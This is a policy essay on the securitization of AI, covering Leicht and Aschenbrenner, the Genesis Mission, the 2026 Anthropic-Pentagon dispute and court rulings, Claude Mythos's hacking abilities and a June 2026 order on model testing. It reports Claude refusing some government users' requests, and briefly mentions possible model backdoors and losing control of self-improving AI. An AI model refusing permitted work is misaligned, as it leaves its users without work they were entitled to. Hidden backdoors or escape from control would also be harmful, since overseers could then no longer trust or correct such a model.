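The policy writer Anton Leicht responded within about a week in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. He objected to an assumption shared by Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks that national security agencies would soon play a leading role in AI. Leicht used "securitization" more loosely than the Copenhagen School does. For him, AI becomes more securitized whenever capabilities, or decisions about them, move from civilian and commercial hands to the security establishment. This meaning is closer to the stages of state control than to the acceptance of a threat.

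In March 2025 he saw few signs of such a shift. AI contracts were a tiny part of the Pentagon's budget. No well-known researchers had gone to work at the Pentagon, and it was not buying chips on a large scale. When Trump presented Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks.

Leicht thought there were good commercial reasons for this. The most promising route to advanced AI involves building products that people pay for, so companies have every incentive to pursue it without public money. By contrast, the government had to pay for the atomic bomb because nobody else would have built it. Venture capital was funding AI development, and investors might withdraw if a government takeover made returns uncertain. American companies were also competing hard with each other, so the state did not need to push a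 complacent monopoly to innovate. He added that the models of the time were worth much more to the economy than to the armed forces, which need greater reliability.

The political obstacles were about as large. Buying data centers or stakes in AI companies would be very expensive, and the part of Trump's coalition that cared most about AI wanted less government spending and less interference. Leicht thought a shock from abroad could remove these barriers, and he accepted that AI might eventually become so capable that the government would almost have to intervene.

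He suspected many people predicted a takeover because they would gain from one. Leading developers could keep competitors out through close ties with the government and security requirements that newcomers could not meet. Defense technology firms could win contracts that last for decades. Safety advocates had found that Republicans would not regulate a commercial product but might listen to arguments about a strategic one. He thought some people said "the government will step in" when they only meant that AI would be very important.

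Such predictions can come true even if no one in government believes them at first. When policy organizations hear that the security agencies are about to take over, they rewrite their proposals to fit, and funders and officials then keep encountering security arguments. Leicht joked about rushing to rename the safety institute a few weeks after Britain had renamed its own. This is plausible, and it means that talk about AI can help cause a government takeover, a possibility Aschenbrenner's account leaves out. But Leicht gave no example of the mechanism producing a government program, and his list of missing evidence suggests that by early 2025 it had mostly changed how people in AI policy wrote.

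### Five costs and the replies to them

Leicht named five drawbacks of putting AI under the security establishment. Aschenbrenner had already answered each of them in a chapter he wrote nine months earlier.

| Leicht's objection | Aschenbrenner's answer |
|---|---|
| Secrecy shuts out experts, voters and public debate | Established institutions constrain the government, while almost nothing constrains a chief executive |
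| Nobody can undo it once secrets, contracts and budgets are in place | Companies will return to civilian uses when the dangerous period is over, as Boeing did with bomber technology |
| Unequal access to AI makes the world less stable and may lead to war | Allies can join the project, and other countries can share its peaceful benefits if they give up their own |
| It damages the competition and investment behind the American lead | The lead is worthless if China can steal the weights |
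| A military race leaves less time for safety | Companies are racing already, and a government with a secure lead could afford to slow down |

Aschenbrenner is most convincing on accountability. Leicht compares a secret government project with an open debate about commercial technology, but a company's most advanced work is also secret, and voters cannot remove its chief executive. This argument for a government project depends on overseers knowing what the project is doing. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project during the war. He wanted Congress involved this time, and suggested Senate confirmation for the project's leaders. This would not satisfy Katzke and Futerman, who doubt that any institution could restrain people who control a superintelligence.

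The Boeing example is weaker. Boeing could sell airliners at no loss to the Air Force because airliners and bombers are different products. A general-purpose AI model may be the same product whether a hospital or an army uses it, which would give security agencies a lasting reason to keep control of it. Nuclear weapons are also a discouraging precedent, since armed forces and alliances came to depend on them.

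To prevent theft, the government could set strict security rules for AI companies and help them catch spies without directing their research. Neither writer examines this middle course closely. If it worked, the threat of theft would justify the first two stages of state control but not a national project. Aschenbrenner replies that only the government can provide enough protection against a determined Chinese effort. He may be right, but providing that protection would not require the government to run the research.

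His answer on safety depends on the United States having a large lead, and both Hendrycks and Abiri give reasons to doubt that it will. If China were close behind, a government project would be under at least as much pressure as the companies are now.

### Existential risk as an argument for military AI

In April 2025, two researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, accused AI companies and safety organizations of using an alleged arms race and speculative "existential" risks to speed up the military use of AI and lower the standards it has to meet (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*).

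Khlaaf and Myers West contrasted this with how engineers and officials had handled nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project, helped found formal risk analysis during the Cold War. He proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the dangers and society's representatives should decide how much danger to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West complained that AI developers now do both. They also objected that developers use established engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" for much looser procedures, so a system can appear to meet military standards when nobody has tested it against them.

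An arms race can make AI errors seem more acceptable because governments weigh them against an enormous loss. If the alternative is defeat by China, an error rate that would ground an aircraft can look tolerable in a targeting system. The argument therefore leads to fewer limits on the state's own use of AI, and a warning could have this effect without giving the state any new power over companies.

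Khlaaf and Myers West treat the arms race and existential risk as parts of one pretext, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. The Commission based its call for a Manhattan Project on the arms race alone. Someone who believes that advanced AI might escape human control also has a reason to keep it out of weapons. In 2026 Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement, came into conflict with the Pentagon over contractual limits on the use of its AI. Khlaaf and Myers West's accusation fits Aschenbrenner better, because he wanted to rebuild the American armed forces around superintelligence within a few years.

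### What the government built

In the months after the Commission's report, fear of China mostly produced help for private companies. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, lists three signs that the United States was moving toward a race: new export controls on chips and models, Biden's order to speed up construction of AI infrastructure, and Trump's support for Stargate. None of these put the government in charge of developing AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state-level AI regulation, which supporters said was necessary to beat China, but Congress did not enact it. Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". Politicians who accept that AI is vital to national power can conclude that the government should not interfere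 with its development.

The closest thing to the Commission's program came a year after its report. On November 24, 2025, Trump, citing a race for global technology dominance, signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, that called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order resembles the wartime project mostly in its language. Trump told the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into a single platform, train scientific models on federal data, and use AI agents to test hypotheses in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. The department had 270 days to demonstrate the platform on at least one problem. The order does not set AGI as a goal, and it provides for partnerships with AI companies without requiring them to merge.

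It also had no dedicated funding and relied on congressional appropriations. That December the Department of Energy announced a first round of investments in the mission worth a little over $320 million. This was about one percent of the cost of the Manhattan Project, which AI Frontiers puts at about $30 billion in today's money. Stargate's investors had promised between $100 billion and $500 billion.

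The Genesis Mission is a research program that uses AI, run by a department that already funded laboratories and supercomputers. The US government had still announced no program to build AGI when the Cairo Review asked in 2026 what might push it to take control of AI. A secret program is possible, but Leicht expected one to show signs such as prominent researchers leaving for government work and very large chip purchases, and he saw neither in 2025.

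Some of what Leicht observed in 2025 was still true in late 2026. Investor-funded private companies were still competing to build the most advanced models, and the government had not taken over any of the companies. Trump's June 2026 order ruled out licensing, which fits Leicht's view that the president's coalition had little interest in government control.

Leicht's other observations are out of date. He thought the models of the time had marginal military value, but in 2026 Anthropic's engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on cyber operations, and the defense secretary thought one company's models important enough to threaten it with the Defense Production Act. Trump had passed up the chance to describe Stargate as a strategic victory, but ten months later he compared the Genesis Mission to the atomic bomb program. The government also directed a temporary restriction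 on access to Fable 5, a degree of influence over a commercial release that Leicht's account of the politics gave no reason to expect. Aschenbrenner's forecast has not failed yet, since he gave the government until 2028.

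## Anthropic and the US Department of War, 2026

In February 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, got into a dispute with Anthropic over how the armed forces could use its Claude models. The dispute is an obvious example for critics of AI warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the 2023 extinction statement and had recently compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons. The government then threatened to use the law to take his company's product, and tried to cut it off from much of its business.

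### Two limits in a contract

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in her August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Department of War used a separate version, Claude Gov, through other contractors' platforms. The department's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

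Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed, for example, the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the department asked Claude to do.

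In the autumn of 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

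Amodei explained his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, and later in a public statement. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, quotes the statement at length. Amodei argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also wrote that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense, and offered to work with the department to make them more reliable.

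The department held that elected leaders and the officials they appoint, not suppliers, decide how the country fights, within the law. Two incidents made officials more suspicious. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. This appears to be the episode described by the news site Semafor in a passage Thompson quotes. Semafor reported that a senior executive at Palantir, the software company that supplied Claude to the military, came away thinking that Anthropic disapproved of Claude's use in the seizure of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and told the Pentagon.

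Anthropic denied having objected. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The question still understandably worried a military customer, because officials thought they saw signs of a supplier reviewing operations afterwards rather than relying on limits both sides had agreed in advance.

### The ultimatum

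Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

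Amodei refused on February 26, writing that his company could not "in good conscience" accept. He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

President Trump answered on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day. He called Anthropic a radical left company that wanted to dictate how the military fights. He told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not cooperate during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He announced the designation and declared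 that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

OpenAI said late the same day that it had agreed to let the department use its models in classified settings. Amodei wrote in a memo to his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater". The news site The Information later published the memo.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received his letter on March 4. That morning Michael had sent Amodei a revised contract and commented that "we are very close here". Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive the written determination behind the letter until March 19.

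### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws. According to AEI, a conservative think tank, this is part of why the courts reached different results.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A law on defense procurement, which grew out of concern in Congress in 2010 about attacks on military computer systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
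| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | March 26: suspended the government's measures | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military computer system. Techdirt's *Hegseth's War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment* quotes her as saying in March that the law targets covert acts and hacks rather than "overt positions taken during contract negotiations". Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. By August the government no longer relied on that claim. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, but argued that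 it could not trust Anthropic to deliver future versions honestly.

Lin didn't believe distrust was the real reason. Nobody in the department had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Hegseth announced the designation the day after Amodei's public refusal, and one business day later Michael wrote his memo to justify it. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while running the negotiations. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public, which violates the First Amendment. She added that the department was free to buy its AI from someone else.

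The D.C. Circuit judges gave the department more latitude. In April they refused to suspend the designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against having courts manage the supply of AI during an active military conflict (the United States had recently begun bombing Iran). At a May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that a model's unpredictability might be reason enough to see a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

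A divided appeals court ruled for the Pentagon in September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Claude, which Anthropic trains to refuse some tasks, had more than once refused requests from government users. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation. The majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had rejected a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation.

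The two courts weighed some of the same events very differently. One of Claude's refusals to do government work occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial model. Lin regarded it as a technical problem that Anthropic had promptly helped to fix. But a refusal could matter a great deal to a commander who depends on a model, even if the supplier meant no harm.

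Joel Thayer, a lawyer who filed a brief supporting the government, made a similar point about control in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticize officials and decline their business, but thought Judge Lin had overlooked the uncertainty created when the military depends on a supplier that reserves a say over lawful operations. The government's lawyers added that the government could not check a model as it would a piece of hardware, because models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

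That is a serious problem, but it applies equally to the models that replaced Claude, so the government's case depended on its distrust of Anthropic in particular. The limits Anthropic set are some evidence that it might put its own judgment ahead of its customer's, but only weak evidence that it would secretly corrupt a product, since it had stated them openly and offered to leave.

Government lawyers also retreated from Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. They told Lin's court that defense contractors could keep using Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. They also said the Section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system.

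On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request in a brief warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

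At the start of December, one designation against Anthropic had been struck down and the other was in force. The department had not waited for the courts before looking for replacements. In June it was already testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, it expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

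### Thompson's argument

In "Anthropic and Alignment", published within days of Hegseth's announcement, Thompson argued that such a confrontation was to be expected if Amodei was right about how powerful AI would become. Most commentators were instead asking whether the government had treated Anthropic fairly or lawfully.

His argument has five steps.

1. Law depends on someone who can enforce it. Between countries nobody can, so the strongest decide.
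2. Some weapons change who is strongest. The United States can bomb Iran, but North Korea already has nuclear weapons, which makes attacking it far more complicated.
3. AI may become as important as nuclear weapons, or more so. Thompson takes this premise from Amodei.
4. A company that controls such a technology, and insists on deciding how the military may use it, is building a power base that could rival the state. No state will tolerate that.
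5. The company must therefore accept a subordinate position and leave decisions about use to Congress and the president. Otherwise the government will destroy it or remove its chief executive.

Thompson means this as a description of how states behave. He writes that he does not want Anthropic destroyed and would like it to be an American champion in AI. But he distrusts Amodei's judgment and would rather the US government held such power than a company did.

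Thompson also distinguishes his argument from one about democracy, which he finds persuasive too. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense company Anduril, asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should govern the military. He argued that even reasonable-sounding limits would leave executives in charge, because someone has to decide what counts as "autonomous" or "defensive". Luckey's argument is about who ought to decide, while Thompson's is about what a government will do to anyone who gets in its way, and would apply to a dictatorship as well.

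If Thompson is right, the critics of AI warnings have more support than the court rulings suggest, because convincing officials that AI is as important as nuclear weapons would also convince them that no private company can be allowed to control it.

### Testing the premises

The third step relies on a remark Amodei made to Bloomberg in January at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The United States was about to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, and Amodei called the plan crazy and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He was warning his own government about a foreign rival and asking it to tighten export controls, not describing his company as a nuclear power. Thompson says he is taking the analogy literally to see what follows.

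The comparison doesn't fit this case well, because a product can be dangerous in a rival state's hands without giving its maker any military power. Many companies make components that the government will not let them export, and they are not seen as rivals to the Pentagon. Thompson doesn't need the Davos remark, since Amodei has made broader claims about how powerful AI will become. But Thompson's premise is about future AI, and he concedes that current models, which the government was dealing with in February, are not powerful enough to rival the military.

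Even if AI becomes comparable to nuclear weapons, the nuclear precedent gives little support to a cabinet secretary who sets a deadline for one company. Congress passed the law that restricts private ownership and use of nuclear material, and the fight over the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 showed that legislators could change even who would run the nuclear program. Congress has passed no law that requires an AI company to sell its models for every lawful purpose. The precedent supports a public decision about who controls AI, with rules that apply to everyone.

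Thompson's first option has Anthropic deferring to Congress as well as the president, and he says the remedy for AI surveillance is new legislation. Both positions would weaken a reply he might make, that laws of this kind only record what the powerful have already decided. Amodei also blamed outdated law. They disagree mainly about what should happen until Congress acts. Thompson would let the government do whatever existing law permits, and Amodei would let suppliers refuse.

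The government singled out Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google and xAI also build frontier models. This is some evidence against the fourth step, because if independent control of such models were intolerable, all four companies should have been in trouble. It is not decisive, because Hegseth said the other suppliers would never claim a veto, and Thompson's theory predicts that the government will leave cooperative companies alone.

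A better objection is that a contract clause does little to reduce a company's independence. OpenAI remained a private company that decided what to train and whom to sell to. If officials had feared a rival power base, they would probably have sought some control over those decisions too, but in this dispute their demands concerned only the department's use. Anthropic's offer to help the department switch suppliers also fits poorly with an attempt to control the military, because a company can refuse to sell for certain purposes without stopping its customer from pursuing them.

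The last step leaves out the possibility of switching suppliers, which the department did when it disliked Anthropic's terms. Thompson himself notes that one could see this as the right outcome. By December Anthropic had neither submitted nor collapsed. The government's lawyers pointed out in court that the company's valuation had risen, though Lin attributed its survival in part to her injunction.

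But the department can buy elsewhere only while several companies have comparable models. In April, officials who had just called Anthropic a security threat were discussing how agencies might use Claude Mythos, the company's new model with unusual cyber abilities. If one company had a model that the armed forces needed and no competitor could match, the government would have a much stronger motive to impose its terms. Thompson's argument applies to that situation better than to the one in February.

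### Which levers officials should have

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew a different lesson and worries that AI safety regulation gives officials powers they can abuse. He joined several think tanks and other writers in a court brief supporting Anthropic.

His worry is about the second route to state control, where limits on companies give officials power over them. The dispute shows that this worry is reasonable. Congress wrote Section 3252 with foreign intelligence services and terrorists in mind, and Hegseth used it against an American company that would not change a contract. An official with the added power to license models could have threatened to stop Anthropic from selling Claude to anyone, and might have found a safety reason to do it.

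But the laws Hegseth used or threatened to use were two procurement laws and the Defense Production Act, not safety regulations. Officials already have a great deal of power to hurt a company, so declining to pass safety laws would not have protected Anthropic. Lin could strike down the first designation partly because Congress had defined the risk narrowly and prescribed steps that Hegseth skipped. Likewise, a safety law that set precise standards, required officials to publish their reasons and allowed a quick appeal would be harder to misuse than one that let an official act on a general judgment about danger.

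The investor Marc Andreessen accused people in AI safety of inconsistency because they had called for the government to control AI and then objected when it tried. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, replied that the form of government control matters as well as the amount. A person can consistently support requiring every developer to test its models for dangerous abilities, which restrains what companies do to the public, and oppose ordering one developer to drop its limits on surveillance, which removes a restraint on the state.

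Wiblin's answer is correct but incomplete, and Andreessen's charge is stronger when applied to who should decide. Anthropic has argued for years that companies should not be the only judges of what is safe, but here it asked to be the judge of two uses that the law might allow. Its best defense is that any seller may decline to sell, though, as Thayer pointed out, that defense weakens as the country depends more on the seller.

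### What moved the officials

The critics' argument depends on officials accepting a warning about AI, but in this case officials mostly rejected one. Hegseth privately called Anthropic's concerns understandable but did not change his demand. In his January order, he promised to replace "utopian idealism" about responsible AI with realism.

The reasons officials gave in February and March were fairly consistent. Trump objected to a company dictating to the military. Hegseth wanted "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of seeking a veto. In his memo, Michael complained about terms stricter than the law, a role for Anthropic in approving operations, the company's hostility in the press and its question about how the military had used Claude. According to MeriTalk, acting attorney general Todd Blanche also said after the April ruling that the military needs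 full access to Anthropic's models. None of them argued that the state had to control AI because it might cause a catastrophe, or cited Amodei's comparison with nuclear weapons.

Two details point slightly the other way. Hegseth mocked Anthropic for the rhetoric of "effective altruism", a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. He evidently knew about the warnings, but he treated them as a cover for arrogance. Michael wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and may contain hidden biases or backdoors, which safety researchers also say. But he used this to argue against one supplier, and he wrote his memo after Hegseth had announced the decision, so the memo is poor evidence of what persuaded anyone.

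The dates also count against the idea that warnings of catastrophe provoked the government. Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023. Over the next two years, the department cleared his company for secret work and gave it a large contract. The department demanded unrestricted use in the autumn of 2025, before his remark in Davos, and then extended the demand to all suppliers. Government lawyers used much the same chronology to argue that Anthropic's long record of safety advocacy had not led to government action before the company refused the contract term. They had a legal motive to say so, since punishing a company for its opinions is unconstitutional, but the facts support them on this point.

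Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism of the department in early 2026 was a substantial cause of the designation. That criticism included a long January essay in which Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and called for firm limits on what democratic governments may do with AI. He was warning about danger from the state itself, so officials could resent the warning without believing that AI threatened humanity.

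The department would almost certainly have demanded unrestricted use whatever Amodei had said in public, and Anthropic would probably have lost its contract if it refused. The two courts disagree about whether a quiet refusal would also have led to the designation. The D.C. Circuit majority attributed the designation to the contract term, while Lin thought the publicity was decisive. The evidence on timing favors Lin's view, particularly because Michael was still trying to close a deal the day after Hegseth signed the designation.

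Concern about AI's dangers did help start the conflict in a less direct way, by making Anthropic less willing to compromise. The company told Lin's court that giving up the two limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. A company less worried about the technology might have signed in December. The critics' argument, however, requires that this concern made the government more afraid.

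The government also ended up with less control over Anthropic than it had wanted. By threatening to use the Defense Production Act, Hegseth attempted compulsory operational integration, the third stage of state control, but he excluded the company instead. His interest in Claude as a military asset seems to have come from the department's own experience with it since 2024.

The designation may still have increased the government's influence over the rest of the industry. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared being treated the same way, without findings or a hearing. If other AI companies decide it is safer to leave limits out of their contracts, the department will have gotten the terms it wanted without a new law.

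## Claude Mythos, the June 2026 executive order and the Fable 5 restriction

In April 2026, while Anthropic was fighting its supply chain designation in court, it announced a model it considered too dangerous to sell to the public. Within ten weeks, the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using the model, President Trump had signed an order on testing similar models, and the Commerce Department had forced a closely related model offline. This is the closest recent case of a government becoming involved after a company warned about its own product.

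### A model too dangerous to sell

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. According to Quartz (2026), the company said the model could find and exploit software flaws by itself, better than all but the most skilled human security researchers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes this to the model's general programming skill, since a model that can understand and change complex software can also find flaws in it. If that is right, any company that builds a model good enough at programming will also have built one that can hack, whether or not the company warns anybody.

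Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a consortium instead of releasing it publicly. The model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, and Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

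The company also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and tests. This was the first time it had done so for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

In the terms of securitization theory, Anthropic described a risk rather than a threat, because it named no enemy, described a danger to everyone who relies on software, and proposed repairing the software. But it also directly briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, so the warning reached people who could act on it.

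### The National Security Agency as a user

The NSA, which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, is part of the Department of War. While the department was telling the courts that Anthropic's products were a security risk, the NSA was using Mythos Preview, according to two sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (April 19, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify this (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). The NSA was reportedly scanning its own systems for weaknesses, according to eWeek's *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic's Mythos AI Despite 'Supply Chain Risk' Designation*.

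Two days later, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA did not have the model. A spy agency had access to Mythos Preview before the agency responsible for defending civilian networks did. The reason for the difference is unclear. Critics of AI warnings could take it as a sign that the government saw the model as an asset, although Anthropic had described it as a hazard. But searching one's own networks for flaws is what Anthropic wanted its partners to do.

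The Cairo Review mentions reports from early June that the NSA was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks, presumably to prepare for attacks. If those reports are accurate, the agency had begun using a hazard as a weapon within two months. But the NSA was breaking into foreign networks long before anyone warned about AI. It only had to know that a better tool existed, and it would have learned that from an ordinary product launch.

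### The order Trump postponed

By May the White House was preparing an executive order in response to Mythos, according to Fortune (2026). At one point officials considered rules like those the Food and Drug Administration uses to approve medicines. The draft that reached Trump was much weaker. It let companies voluntarily share new models with the government for up to 90 days before release and, according to Semafor, did not create a licensing regime. OpenAI supported it. Google and Microsoft had agreed that month to give the government access to their models for national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

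Trump was due to sign the order in front of AI executives on May 21, but postponed the signing a few hours beforehand. He had spoken with Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, who had stepped down as his AI adviser in March. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead". Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quoted an anonymous source who said Trump simply hated regulation, and who dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted", meaning people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

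This fits poorly with the critics' argument in two ways. Trump publicly gave rivalry with China as his reason for avoiding control, whereas the critics expect that rivalry to push a government toward it. And if the anonymous source described the mood correctly, the order's association with people who warn about AI made it harder to pass, though the source may have been speaking mainly for the order's opponents.

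### The order he signed

Trump signed a revised version of the order on June 2. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, describes two notable changes from the May draft. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had pushed for 14. The lead agencies also had to consult the secretary of commerce, in addition to the officials already listed.

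The text, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process.

1. The NSA, the Treasury and CISA develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the NSA sets a threshold, also classified, above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
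4. If so, the developer can let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before giving it to any other trusted partner.
5. The developer and the government together choose the partners who will get early access.

The order makes every step that involves a developer voluntary. It also states that nothing in its relevant section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

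Most of the rest of the order concerns defense against hackers. Trump told agencies to improve federal network security and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools. He also ordered the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and the government could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

Unlike President Biden's 2023 order, Trump's does not mention models that escape human control. It covers only hacking, and cites national security and "global AI dominance" as its reasons. Officials had taken up Anthropic's warnings about an immediate danger to computer networks, but not its larger fears about humanity's future.

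The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that the order gives an intelligence agency, the NSA, the lead role in evaluating commercial AI. This choice matters because the NSA has the expertise but also an interest in using whatever it finds. When biologists asked for oversight of gene splicing in the 1970s, they went to a health agency, which had no use for a weapon. Ropes & Gray also warned that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary process.

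### Anthropic's essay on self-improving AI

Two days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic published an essay about a different danger, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. The company said this was not inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", and that people might lose control of the resulting systems. It wrote that slowing development would probably be good if there were an effective way to do it. It wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause, and promised research on how governments and companies could check that others were keeping to one.

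Unlike the warning about Mythos, this one was on behalf of humanity, and Anthropic asked for coordination between countries. The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers at Georgia Tech, objected. It doubted that self-improvement would produce an all-powerful autonomous system. It also argued that a pause could not work, because every government would have reason to cheat and nobody could punish a large country that did. Finally, it argued that an effective pause would require worldwide surveillance and control of computing.

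The Internet Governance Project's third objection was that "the real risk here is the militarization of AI". It argued that Anthropic's account of the dangers strengthens an existing American tendency to see AI as a weapon in the competition with China. It pointed out that software flaws endanger all users, yet the government had assigned model reviews to its national security agencies. Once officials treat a technology as a weapon, they can override individual rights and commercial freedom. The group's example was encryption, which the government classified as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep from civilians.

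The objection about militarization does not depend on the other two, and the reports about the NSA and Chinese networks lend it some support. But the essay came out after the order, so it cannot have caused it. Encryption is also an odd example of the harm warnings do, because by the Internet Governance Project's account, the government restricted it to preserve its own ability to spy on people. That suggests an agency will militarize a technology it finds useful even if nobody warns of catastrophe, which is a good reason to worry about the NSA's role but not to blame Anthropic for it.

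The Internet Governance Project makes a stronger case about the surveillance that a pause would require. Anthropic accepted that someone would have to verify compliance, but had not yet said who would do it or how to keep the inspectors from using what they learned.

### Eighteen days under export controls

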